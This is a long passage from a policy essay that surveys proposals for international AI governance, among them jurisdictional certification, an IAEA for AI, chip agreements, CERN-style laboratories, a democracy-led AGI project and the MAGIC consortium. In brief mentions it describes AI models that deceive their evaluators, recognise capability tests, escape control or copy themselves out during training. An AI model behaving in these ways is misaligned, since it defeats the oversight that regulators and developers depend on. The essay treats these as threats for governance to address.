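In April 2023, before OpenAI called for a new agency, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, proposed an International Agency for AI in *The Economist*. It would be a neutral, non-profit organization in which governments, companies, academics and civil society would work on technical and regulatory solutions. This is closer to a forum with a research programme than to an inspectorate.

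Reuel then helped to write a far more detailed design. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would practise jurisdictional certification, meaning that it would judge how well each state regulates AI. The system would work as follows:

1. Through the IAIO, states agree on minimum standards for how a government should oversee civilian AI.
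2. Each state applies the standards through its own law. National authorities license developers, supervise them and hold them liable for harm.
3. The IAIO examines whether the state's oversight meets the standards and certifies the state as a whole. It does not certify firms or individual AI projects.
4. Certified states ban imports from uncertified ones if AI went into the goods at any point in the supply chain.
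5. Certified states can also refuse to export specialized chips and other inputs for AI to uncertified ones.

The IAIO could make both trade restrictions conditions of certification. Otherwise a certified state could profit by selling chips to a country that everyone else was boycotting.

If a country lets its companies release powerful models without testing them, the IAIO withholds certification. The country's software firms then lose their customers in certified states, and so do its car makers if they use AI to design their cars. This gives exporters who have never trained a model a reason to demand better regulation from their government. International aviation already works a little like this, since the United States restricts airlines from countries whose safety oversight falls short of ICAO's standards.

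Certifying states has practical advantages over inspecting laboratories directly. A national regulator can enter a company's offices, fine it and take away its licence, which an international body usually cannot do. Companies would have to show their secrets only to their own government, and governments would not have to admit foreign inspectors. States could also keep different legal systems as long as the results met the common minimum.

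The disadvantage is that the IAIO depends on regulators who may be incompetent or too close to the companies they supervise. A country might have excellent laws but nobody at its regulator who can evaluate a frontier model. The IAIO could notice the lack of staff, but it would be much less likely to notice that a particular model had deceived its evaluators.

Import bans are easy to apply to a chatbot but much harder to apply to a shirt whose manufacturer used AI to plan deliveries. As more companies use AI, a strict ban would cover nearly everything an uncertified country sells. This would make it a powerful sanction but also very expensive for the certified states imposing it, so they would probably hesitate to use it against a large trading partner.

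#### What a civilian regime leaves out

Certification could reduce misuse by criminals, since the standards might require developers to secure their models and test them for dangerous capabilities. It could also reduce loss of control in commercial laboratories. Certification would help with both problems by making it less profitable for states to undercut one another's rules. Limiting the regime to civilian AI makes it easier for governments to accept, because few would let outsiders assess their military programmes.

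The drawback is that the system would not cover misuse by a state's own armed forces. A government could regulate its companies well while its army used AI to develop biological weapons. The IAIO would also not cover loss of control in a military laboratory, even though secrecy and pressure to beat a rival may make it more likely there.

IAEA inspectors also check civilian programmes in countries without nuclear weapons, but they do so to detect diversion to military use. The IAIO would only check whether a state regulates civilian AI properly, so certification itself would not reveal that a company had given its model to the army. A government might even declare a troublesome project military to avoid IAIO oversight. Export controls on chips would provide some restraint, since a country that lost its certification would also find it harder to supply its military laboratories, but they would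 not restrain a country that kept its certification.

### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, tries to combine national regulation with international inspection in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield describes four institutions that could develop over years or decades. Access to advanced AI chips links them, because companies and countries would need to follow the rules to get enough for frontier training.

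#### Domestic regulation

National governments would require developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, which Belfield puts at 10^26 FLOP and expects to rise over time. Rules could become stricter in four areas:

- Before training, a developer would give evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Regulators might eventually have to approve it in advance, as they already do for rocket launches.
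- Developers would protect model weights better. Belfield cites a five-level scale from the research organization RAND and reports that in 2024 no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates.
- Large data centres would report how their chips are used. In one proposed method, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation.
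- Independent bodies would test models during and after training, and regulators could refuse to authorize a release.

Belfield attributes the early rules mostly to governments' fear that AI would help malicious actors make cyberweapons and biological weapons, but the independent tests would also look for loss of control. Of his four institutions, this one deals most directly with criminals and unsafe developers, but it offers no protection against the government that runs it. National rules can also change quickly. Belfield relied partly on a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

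#### The International AI Agency

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency (IAIA) that would write common standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and access to AI. This combination is copied from the IAEA, whose statute requires it both to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to prevent military use of its assistance. The IAIA would encourage frontier AI while ensuring, as far as it could, that nobody developed or deployed it unsafely or insecurely.

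Unlike the IAIO, the agency would monitor companies and their computing facilities, and might inspect them itself. Belfield regards the difference as one of degree. In his account, the agency would grow out of existing cooperation. National AI safety institutes would first test models and agree on methods, and governments would turn the results into common standards at international AI summits. Monitoring could then begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Remote monitoring of chips and visits to data centres would come last.

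Belfield points out that the IAEA also began modestly, and its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. This is an encouraging precedent for intrusive inspection, but time matters more for AI if capabilities grow quickly. A body that spent its first decade checking published documents might still have no inspectors when developers first built a system they could not control.

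The IAIA would help prevent misuse mainly by exposing countries where lax rules make models easy to steal or abuse. It would help prevent loss of control by giving governments some assurance that their rivals were not skipping safety tests. Visits to data centres could also uncover secret work by a state, but only if the agency were allowed to visit government facilities.

#### The Secure Chips Agreement

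Belfield models the third institution on the NPT and brings back jurisdictional certification as the condition for trade. States could import the most advanced AI chips only if the IAIA had certified their regulation. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry. Later steps include random audits, records of who has held each chip, and hardware features that support monitoring.

The agreement targets countries and companies that would otherwise train dangerous systems in secret, whatever their motive. A state that wants AI for weapons would struggle to get the chips, and a careless state would have to regulate its developers before it could get them. The agreement is weakest against countries that can manufacture competitive chips themselves, because they would lose little by staying outside and the threat of exclusion might persuade them to expand production.

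#### The allied partnership

The United States, its allies and private companies could train frontier models together in a few highly secure facilities. Belfield believes such a project could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than separate efforts by technology companies or single governments. Concentrating the work would leave thieves with fewer targets and reduce competition among the members, who could then spend longer on safety.

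But countries outside the alliance might see the same project as a plan for military superiority. China could respond by speeding up its own programme, which would increase the risk of loss of control on both sides. Belfield makes agreements with adversaries the last phase of the partnership, and by then a race might be well under way.

Sorted by threat, the four institutions have quite different strengths:

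| Institution | Misuse by criminals and other private actors | Misuse by states | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Strong for new frontier models | Almost none, since the state regulates itself | Strong if the tests work |
| International AI Agency | Indirect, through better national rules | Some, if inspectors can enter state facilities | Reduces pressure to skip tests |
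| Secure Chips Agreement | Prevents large new training runs but not use of existing models | Strong, except against states that make their own chips | Keeps frontier training out of unregulated countries |
| Allied partnership | Makes theft harder | Members restrain one another, but nobody restrains the alliance | Less competition among allies, perhaps more with rivals |

### Iran, Syria and Russia

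All these designs depend on what happens when a state breaks the rules. Wasil looks for evidence in the track records of the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the treaty banning chemical weapons. The OPCW can send inspectors to any member state, with only 12 hours' notice for a "challenge inspection".

Iran began a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Iranian whistleblowers revealed it, and IAEA inspectors then established that Iran had violated the NPT. UN sanctions led to negotiations and eventually to an agreement that took effect in 2016. Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, which greatly weakened the agreement.

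When Wasil wrote in November 2024, other governments were still trying to preserve the Iran nuclear deal, but it has since collapsed. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, UN sanctions returned that September, and by May 2026 Fox Business was referring to an "ongoing war in Iran". The inspectors had done much of what a verification body can do, but they could not keep the major powers committed to the agreement.

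In 2021 the OPCW found Syria in violation and suspended some of its privileges as a member. Russia, which supported the Syrian government and has a veto in the Security Council, blocked stronger measures there. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council and faced American sanctions, but Wasil found that the OPCW had opened no official investigation into the alleged violations.

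These precedents are discouraging for an AI agency that relies on the Security Council. The United States and China lead frontier AI development, and both have a veto. The Council could act against a smaller country with a secret data centre, but not against either of the two states whose systems would probably be the most dangerous.

The designs by Trager and by Belfield use trade measures, which have the important advantage of avoiding the veto in the UN Security Council. Each certified country can close its market or withhold its chips without a vote there. But trade measures are weakest against the largest economies. Many countries could refuse software from a small uncertified state, but few could do without American chips and AI services. The United States and its allies would hold most of the leverage under the Secure Chips Agreement, so the agreement would do little to make the United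 States itself comply.

The three cases concern deliberate violations by governments, so they are better evidence about misuse than about loss of control. A state whose own researchers are losing control of a system may welcome outside help, so the greater problem is responding in time. More than a decade passed between the exposure of Iran's programme and the agreement that limited it, but a developer whose system was escaping might have only hours. Protection against loss of control therefore has to rely mostly on checks before and during training, when a regulator can still stop the run.

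Wasil argues that such institutions are still useful because trusted inspectors give governments information they could not easily get elsewhere. He adds that compliance normally rises and falls with political conditions. Belfield is more positive and rejects the claim that the IAEA has "already failed", citing assessments that credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. The Iranian case is consistent with both judgments, since the IAEA established the facts and governments then failed to maintain a settlement.

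### Does AI spread too easily to inspect?

An AI agency may also lack an advantage that the IAEA had at its founding. Atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities, so governments knew the danger was real. Wasil notes that experts still argue about whether and when AI will pose comparable threats. Belfield replies that major governments already agree that frontier AI could endanger national security, and that testing will supply evidence where scientists disagree. Agreement about misuse will probably come sooner than agreement about loss of control, because a test can show that a model helps people attack computer networks, while it is harder to show in a laboratory that a future system would escape human control.

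Even governments that agree about the danger of AI may be unable to contain it. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, which nobody can do with uranium, and an inspector who finds one copy cannot tell how many others exist.

Belfield accepts this about finished models but not about their training. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, a lot of electricity and buildings that are hard to hide. He cites projections that by 2030 a training run could use 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The data centre would need tens of millions of advanced chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. The supply chain is also unusually concentrated. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, while nuclear goods under export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

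An inspectorate could therefore concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Belfield compares a training run to enriching uranium, an industrial process that inspectors can watch before it produces anything dangerous. This reply is convincing when the danger comes from a new and unusually capable system, as in most accounts of loss of control, or from a state that wants to build such a system in secret.

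The reply is much less convincing for misuse of models that already exist. If a thief steals a model's weights, the data centre where the developer trained it no longer matters, and anyone can download an open-weight model without stealing it. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the frontier of 2026 and become widely available. An agency that watched only the largest training runs would have nothing to inspect when a criminal downloaded one of these models.

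Belfield also admits that his argument depends on a continuing link between capability and computing power. It would weaken if developers found much more efficient methods or learned to spread training across many small sites. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that requires 10^26 FLOP today would need little more than 10^24 FLOP after four years, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would no longer cover it. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it continues to affect only a few frontier systems. That suits preventing loss of control, but to prevent misuse the agency would have to lower the threshold and supervise many more developers.

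In a 2023 post, OpenAI hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make an inspection agency workable. It also argued that preventing superintelligence altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime, partly because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders is growing. Falling costs would make inspection harder too. But inspection is easier than enforcing a ban as long as the agency needs to watch only the leading projects, because enforcing a ban would require finding every attempt.

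A capability threshold would avoid some of these difficulties. OpenAI's later statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and would require developers to prove their safeguards before they pass each successive level. It favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The main condition for the first level would be that people can still monitor the model.

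However, regulators often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained it, which is why Belfield prefers a compute threshold. An agency could use computing power to decide who must report a training run, and measured capability to decide what the developer may do next. A secret project would have to evade the reporting requirement, while a model that recognized its capability tests might pass them even if its developer had reported everything honestly.

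## Joint research centres modeled on CERN

An international research centre might develop the reliable tests of control that inspectors still lack. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, calls an AI research coalition inspired by CERN an "increasingly prominent proposal" among some academics and policymakers.

The phrase "CERN for AI" can mean three different things:

- A centre that only does safety research. It would study systems that others have built and look for ways to make them safer, as the AI Safety Project in the 2023 scheme would.
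- A centre that builds frontier AI. Its supporters expect an international laboratory to take more care than companies or governments that are competing with one another.
- A regional project to catch up. Countries without leading AI companies would pool their money and computing so that they need not rely on American or Chinese systems.

CERN does no military work, and its founding convention requires it to make its results public. A safety research centre could follow that rule for most of its findings. The other two kinds of centre would produce models that people could steal or misuse, so they would have to keep much of their work secret. They resemble CERN more in how members would fund them than in how they would operate.

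### Hogarth's Island

In April 2023, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who later chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, made one of the earliest and strictest proposals in an article for the *Financial Times*. In *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, Al-Sibai reports that Hogarth recalled a machine learning researcher telling him the world was on the brink of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Hogarth proposed an "Island", which Wasil describes as a highly secure joint international laboratory that would study superintelligence while governments prohibited such research everywhere else.

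The secure facility makes it harder for a system to escape or for a spy to steal its weights. The prohibition is meant to remove the competition that might tempt researchers to hurry. Without it, the Island would be another laboratory in the race, and probably a slow one, because strict security would hinder its work.

Because of the prohibition, the Island also needs an inspectorate to find secret AGI projects in other countries. Wasil thinks a joint laboratory would have only a limited time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, to learn how to build superintelligence safely. The length would depend on tension between the great powers, government spending on verification and enforcement, and technical breakthroughs.

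The Island is mainly meant to prevent loss of control. It would also guard against theft, but it would do little to stop people from misusing the models that companies already sell.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prefers many research sites to one. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) argues that regulation could fail because some countries may have weak rules, companies or armed forces may neglect safety in order to compete, and terrorists may ignore the rules. He therefore wants a "Plan B", in which public-interest laboratories develop AI systems that can defend people against "rogue AIs".

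Bengio uses that term for powerful AI systems that try to carry out harmful goals, whether or not any human intended the outcome, so it deliberately covers both misuse and loss of control. One of his examples is a cyberattack in which millions of computer viruses coordinate in a way no human team could devise. Defenders of a hospital's network would need much the same tools whether a criminal launched the attack or an AI system acted on its own, so combining the two threats makes more sense here than in most proposals. The difference matters again inside the laboratories, where an operator might seize a defensive system for private ends or the staff might lose control of it. Bengio wants safeguards against both.

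The network would have several layers:

1. Independent non-profit laboratories in a number of democracies do the research. Governments provide most of the money but do not run the laboratories.
2. An umbrella organization coordinates them, sets their governance and safety standards, and may pool computing and part of the funding.
3. A globally representative body sets standards and safety protocols for all countries, including those outside the network. Bengio suggests a link with an institution such as the United Nations, partly to stop a few rich countries from accumulating power at the expense of poorer ones.

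The proposals for joint research centres clearly assign research and standard-setting to an institution, but they give none the job of inspecting outsiders. Bengio leaves the supervision of companies mainly to regulation, which he recommends separately.

In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, a short summary on his website, Bengio says the plan depends on avoiding both a single point of failure and an excessive concentration of economic, political and military power. If one member stopped being a democracy, the others would have AI of similar strength. If one laboratory accidentally created a rogue system, that system would face several others at least as capable. The network's rules would also forbid laboratories from using AI to gain military or economic dominance, since that could start an arms race.

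The laboratories would share their work with one another but keep much of it from everyone else. Bengio argues that an attacker could design around any defence the researchers published, and that a rogue AI with internet access could read the same papers. The laboratories would also keep secret any discovery that made AI more capable. They would pass safe applications in medicine or climate science to universities and companies, and probably share some safety methods with all countries.

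This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to confirm that the work is defensive. A government outside the network would see a group of democracies building very powerful AI in secret, with help from their national security agencies. Bengio relies on multilateral checks to keep the laboratories to their mission, but members control those checks.

Even with a defensive mission, the laboratories would have to build frontier AI. Bengio wants their systems to surpass rogue AIs, which he expects people to build from the latest published research. If so, the laboratories could stay ahead by keeping their new discoveries secret. But a rogue system could also come from a leading company that keeps its own methods secret, and the public laboratories would then have to be ahead of the best-funded developers in the world.

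### Hassabis's research centre, monitor and umbrella body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has suggested giving research and inspection to separate organizations. Wasil quotes him as calling a CERN for AI the "best path for the final few years" of the effort to build AGI, because it would improve safety. According to DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025), he wanted an international research hub of this kind to work on the last steps to AGI, and an oversight body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. A third body, like the United Nations, would be above the other two.

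A good reason to keep the researchers and the monitors apart is that a centre that inspected its own competitors could learn their secrets or declare their work unsafe to protect its lead. A separate monitor has less reason to do either. But if the monitor looked only for unsafe projects outside the centre, the world's most advanced system would go uninspected, so the umbrella body would also need the power to send the monitor into the centre.

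In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis said he worried most about misuse, by anyone from individuals to "rogue nations", and about loss of control. He thought the size of the risk of losing control was unknown, because leading researchers disagree about it, and he wanted careful research to measure it before the systems arrive.

The research centre mainly addresses loss of control. The monitor could help against both misuse and loss of control, since a secret project might be hostile or reckless. Neither would do much to stop a criminal with access to an ordinary model. Hassabis called the problem of giving good actors access while denying it to bad ones "a really hard conundrum". Someone would have to decide who may use the centre's systems, most naturally the umbrella body.

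#### The American standards body of 2026

In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Hassabis as wanting more international coordination on safety, "although that's very hard with geopolitics as it is today". *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the much more detailed plan he published that July, begins with one country and contains no joint research centre.

The United States would create a Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that supervises American brokers under government oversight. The process would work as follows:

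1. The Standards Body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that scores high enough counts as "Frontier-class", whichever country it comes from and whether it is open or closed.
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The Standards Body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories, tests what the model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields. It also looks for deception and for attempts to get around safety measures.
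4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition for releasing a frontier model in the American market.

If the danger became serious enough, the Standards Body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that Hassabis wanted most of its board members to be independent and hoped it would be operating before the end of the year. Industry would provide most of the money.

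The 2026 plan divides the work differently from the earlier arrangement. One national organization, the Standards Body, would both write the standards and test the models. Safety research would stay with the companies, and the Standards Body would encourage them to fund it properly. Hassabis hopes that other countries will use the American framework as a starting point for shared standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says it is unclear why rivals, notably China, would heed an American body. Access to the American market is one reason, but it would have little effect on a Chinese company that sells only in China.

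Misuse is more prominent in the newer plan. Hassabis told Axios that current cyber risks were "warning shots" and that within 18 months open-source models might have the same capabilities, along with much graver biological and nuclear ones. Testing before release works well against misuse, since most outsiders cannot misuse a model until its developer releases it. It works less well against loss of control, because a company may give a new system access to its own servers months before it plans to sell it, and an accident could happen before any outside test.

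### An AGI project led by democracies

In January 2026 the research organization Forethought published the most concrete design for a centre that would build AGI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes the design as work in progress and says many of the details will probably be wrong. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organization that built a global network of communications satellites, and called "Intelsat for AGI". A footnote in the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, distinguishes the project from both an "IAEA for AI" and a CERN that works only on safety.

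#### Members and votes

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to producing advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but the proposal leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. Both China and Taiwan could join later.

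Members would invest in the project, and their votes would follow their shares:

| Holder | Share of equity | Role in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Can win any ordinary vote alone |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Can help to block major decisions |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Half divided equally, half by population |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% | Countries vote, companies do not |

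Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could stop the United States. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal mentions only the two-thirds vote. If companies bought the entire 23 percent and their shares did not count in votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, slightly more than two-thirds, and without the founders' separate veto it could make every decision alone.

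The proposal gives the United States so much because the author thinks it would not otherwise join. By joining, the United States would share costs, gain foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. The other countries could also pressure Washington by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets to American AI. The author admits that such threats look unlikely today but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

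#### What the project would do

The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would finance training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The author expects the largest run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if current trends continue.

The project would have close to a legal monopoly on training models with more than 10^27 FLOP, which is ten times the threshold Belfield suggests for domestic reporting. Members could train such a model outside the project only with its approval, and they would have to accept oversight to check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research.

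Countries outside the project that respected the limit and did not attack members would receive part of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude all other non-members from AI-related trade. The project would own its models, and nobody outside would have a right to see the models themselves. Releasing any weights would count as a major decision.

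Forethought's arrangement would combine the roles of researcher and monitor, which Hassabis proposed to separate. The organization building AGI would also decide who else could train large models and would supervise those who did. Its staff might deny a competitor permission for good safety reasons, but they would also have a commercial reason to do so.

#### Power and control

The project is mainly meant to give its developers enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments and to keep any one country from controlling superintelligence. The author thinks even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. The draft treaty also covers misuse, defining a safe model as one that developers have tested to minimize loss of control and that cannot help rogue actors with catastrophic plans, such as developing a new biological weapon.

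Several technical measures would prevent the United States from taking over. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking the whole would require two-thirds of them to agree. The newsletter edition suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a mathematical method in which, for example, any six of nine parts would recover a secret but five would reveal nothing about it.

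This method protects stored weights better than weights in use. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and a government with soldiers at the building might then seize a working copy. The shutdown switches are meant to deal with this, but the author doubts that Washington would accept them. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

The author only tentatively favours the project, because an international organization might be slow or incompetent and would concentrate power more than a well-regulated private industry would. The author has also grown more hesitant since first writing the proposal, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what people want. If so, governments would be accepting a dangerous concentration of power to solve a problem that companies were already solving.

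### European and middle-power projects

Forethought's project gives the United States a majority because it already leads in AI. Other researchers treat that lead as the problem.

#### The Centre for Future Generations

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, responds to European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's call for such an institution. It proposes one meant to improve Europe's economic competitiveness and security from the first day, with a design that could one day advance the world's most capable AI systems responsibly.

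The founding members would be countries in the European Union and the wider European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The first three years would cost €30–35 billion. The EU, member countries and private partners would provide most of the money, and the centre would also earn income by licensing technology and renting out computing power.

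That is far more than Europe's existing AI Factories programme provides. Petropoulos and colleagues calculate that its limit of €400 million per site would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's leading chips, while companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000. But the proposed three-year budget is less than half of the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025 alone. They argue that money need not decide the outcome, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built competitive models with relatively modest resources.

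The research structure borrows from ARPA, the American defence agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund ambitious projects in universities and companies, while in-house teams would handle projects that need closer cooperation and tighter security. At least a quarter of spending on computing and staff would go to basic research, including interpretability and new designs with mathematically guaranteed limits on a system's output. Petropoulos and colleagues set this minimum because they expect resources to shift toward quick commercial results.

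The remaining money could go to building larger systems, applying them to problems such as climate change, and designing better hardware. The centre is therefore only partly a safety laboratory. Its stated aim is "trustworthy" AI, which can mean that hospitals can rely on its diagnoses or that a very capable system will not resist its operators. Interpretability may help with both, but a model that is reliable enough for hospitals may provide little evidence about how a far more capable one would behave.

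A board representing the member countries would have ultimate control, advised by two independent expert boards. One would check whether the work still served the centre's mission, and the other would deal with scaling and deployment. The centre's own institutions would oversee it, and nobody would inspect other developers.

A joint centre could run programmes with different security requirements side by side, with access depending on the work. Sensitive programmes would protect model weights from espionage. Different levels of membership would let more countries join without giving all of them the most sensitive technology.

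#### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is even more explicit that dependence on foreign suppliers is a reason for a joint project. It puts the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the blueprint in November 2025, and Bengio is one of its many co-authors.

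They argue that a country without frontier models risks data theft, worse terms of trade or the sudden loss of a service if it relies on American or Chinese systems. If it avoids them, it may fall behind economically and militarily. They propose that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies in Europe and elsewhere with substantial AI capabilities, develop frontier models together.

An inspectorate would do little about this kind of dependence. If a government ordered its AI companies to stop serving a country during a trade dispute, the harm would come from the refusal to supply the models, even if they had passed every safety test. Only another supplier or a binding promise of access would help.

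Abecassis and colleagues think the bridge powers' existing and planned computing, if coordinated, would probably be enough to produce frontier models within the next few years. Keeping up as frontier models improved would probably take much more investment. By their figures, all countries outside the United States and China together have about 10 percent of the world's AI computing. But the American share is divided among competing companies, so a joint project would not need to match all of it. Members could also share the cost of pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and then concentrate on promising methods that need less computing.

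Talent may be less of an obstacle. According to Abecassis and colleagues, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have already moved to American companies, so the project would have to persuade many of them to leave.

The European and Oxford plans could also change what the United States is willing to accept. European countries created Airbus partly to avoid an American monopoly in passenger jets. Abecassis and colleagues treat it as a precedent to follow, while Forethought lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats that other democracies could use to bring the United States into a shared project.

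### Adding a competitor

The main objection to a centre that builds frontier AI is that it may intensify the race it is supposed to make safer. If a new public laboratory comes close to the leading developers, companies may shorten their tests to stay ahead, and rival governments may spend more. A centre that only studied other developers' models would largely avoid this problem.

Hogarth and Forethought answer that a joint project would replace competitors, because members would stop frontier training elsewhere. This is convincing only if the important competitors join or obey. Forethought concedes that its project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that China's absence could lead to racing or conflict. The benefits for countries in good standing are meant to reduce that danger, but to receive them China would have to stop its own frontier training and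 trust a body with an American majority to keep its promises.

Forethought also accepts that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but would gladly make that trade if the developers gained the ability to stop and start development. One argument for this is that AI systems will eventually do much of the safety research, so a month's pause then would allow far more research than a month's pause now. The argument depends on the project using its lead to pause, which its members might not do if they believed a secret rival was close behind.

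Neither the European nor the Oxford project would have a monopoly, so each would add a competitor if it succeeded. Petropoulos and colleagues would choose research that companies and universities are unlikely to do without the centre, which would limit direct competition at first. Abecassis and colleagues expect high-value industries to pay for AI that they can control and rely on. If they are right, a successful public developer might push companies to compete on reliability as well as capability. However, customers who will pay for fewer errors have less reason to pay for research on whether a future system could escape.

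### Creating a target for theft

A successful centre would also attract spies. If they stole a model's weights, public money would have helped whoever then misused the model or lost control of it.

A multinational project would have more officials and researchers who might leak something than a purely American one, which Forethought lists as a disadvantage. But Forethought expects it to be more secure than private companies because governments would be more involved. It also hopes that sharing the benefits with outsiders will give them less reason to steal. That may work for a country that mainly wants medicines or economic growth, but probably not for one that wants the model for its armed forces.

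The number of sites also matters. Laboratories in Bengio's network would share their discoveries, so a thief who broke into the least secure one might find much of what the others had learned. That sharing would also allow the remaining laboratories to respond if one lost control of a system. Hogarth's Island would have only one site to guard, but if a system escaped, nobody else would have AI of similar strength to use against it.

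## A single permitted developer: the Multinational AGI Consortium and A Narrow Path

Hogarth sketched his Island in one newspaper article. Six months later, in October 2023, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) set out a similar idea in much more detail. MAGIC would be an international organization and the only one allowed to build AI above a set limit. It would replace today's leading companies at the frontier, whereas joint centres without a monopoly would compete with them.

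The consortium has four defining features. It is exclusive, because signatory states forbid all other advanced AI development. It is safety-focused, so its researchers look for designs they can understand and control before they make anything more capable. It is secure enough to keep its models from leaking or being stolen. It is also collective, because member states support it and share the benefits.

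### Why an audit comes too late

Most proposals for inspection let a company train a model and then test the result. Hausenloy and colleagues consider this insufficient because a system's abilities may grow quickly during training. If a model becomes able to copy itself to outside machines in the third month of a four-month training run, auditors who arrive in the fifth month are at least a month late. Governments regulate biological weapons before anyone engineers one, and Hausenloy and colleagues want AI treated the same way. They call for constant oversight during development, with the means to abort a training run at the first signs of danger. They think this requires a single facility and a moratorium everywhere else.

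The timing argument supports checks during training better than it supports a monopoly. Two other plans would add oversight while letting companies keep building AI. Belfield's regulators would test models during training. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would audit models, information security and company governance above a compute threshold, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

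*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a companion paper written for the first AI Safety Summit, gives a stronger reason for going further. AI companies had begun to publish voluntary policies under which they would keep scaling up their models until tests revealed a dangerous capability. Miotti objects that such tests work only if auditors have a complete list of dangerous capabilities and an accurate test for each, and nobody has either. Nor did any company know how to make a model safe once a test had found it dangerous, so an inspector could stop the run but could not tell the company how to fix the model.

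MAGIC's staff would lack the same tests and remedies. The monopoly would change their incentives, since no competitor could overtake them while they waited for better evidence, but it would not make the evidence easier to interpret.

### How the moratorium would work

The ban on other developers relies mainly on computing power:

1. Signatory states order cloud-computing companies to block training runs above a set size.
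2. States check that the others are enforcing the rule. This could involve visits to data centres, as in proposals for an IAEA for AI.
3. Members track the specialized chips that AI training needs, for example in a chip directory.
4. Members refuse to export those chips, their designs and the equipment for making them to countries that stay outside or break the rules.

Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first step to require no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. That holds for a start-up that rents its computers, but Google trains its models in its own data centres and would have to enforce the moratorium on itself. For developers like Google, the moratorium would depend much more on outside checks and on records of who owns the chips.

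The paper proposes capping computing power partly because a cap would apply to almost any type of AI system. It also cites an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organizations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model. The paper predicts that this number will grow as chips become cheaper and more money flows into AI.

### The two thresholds

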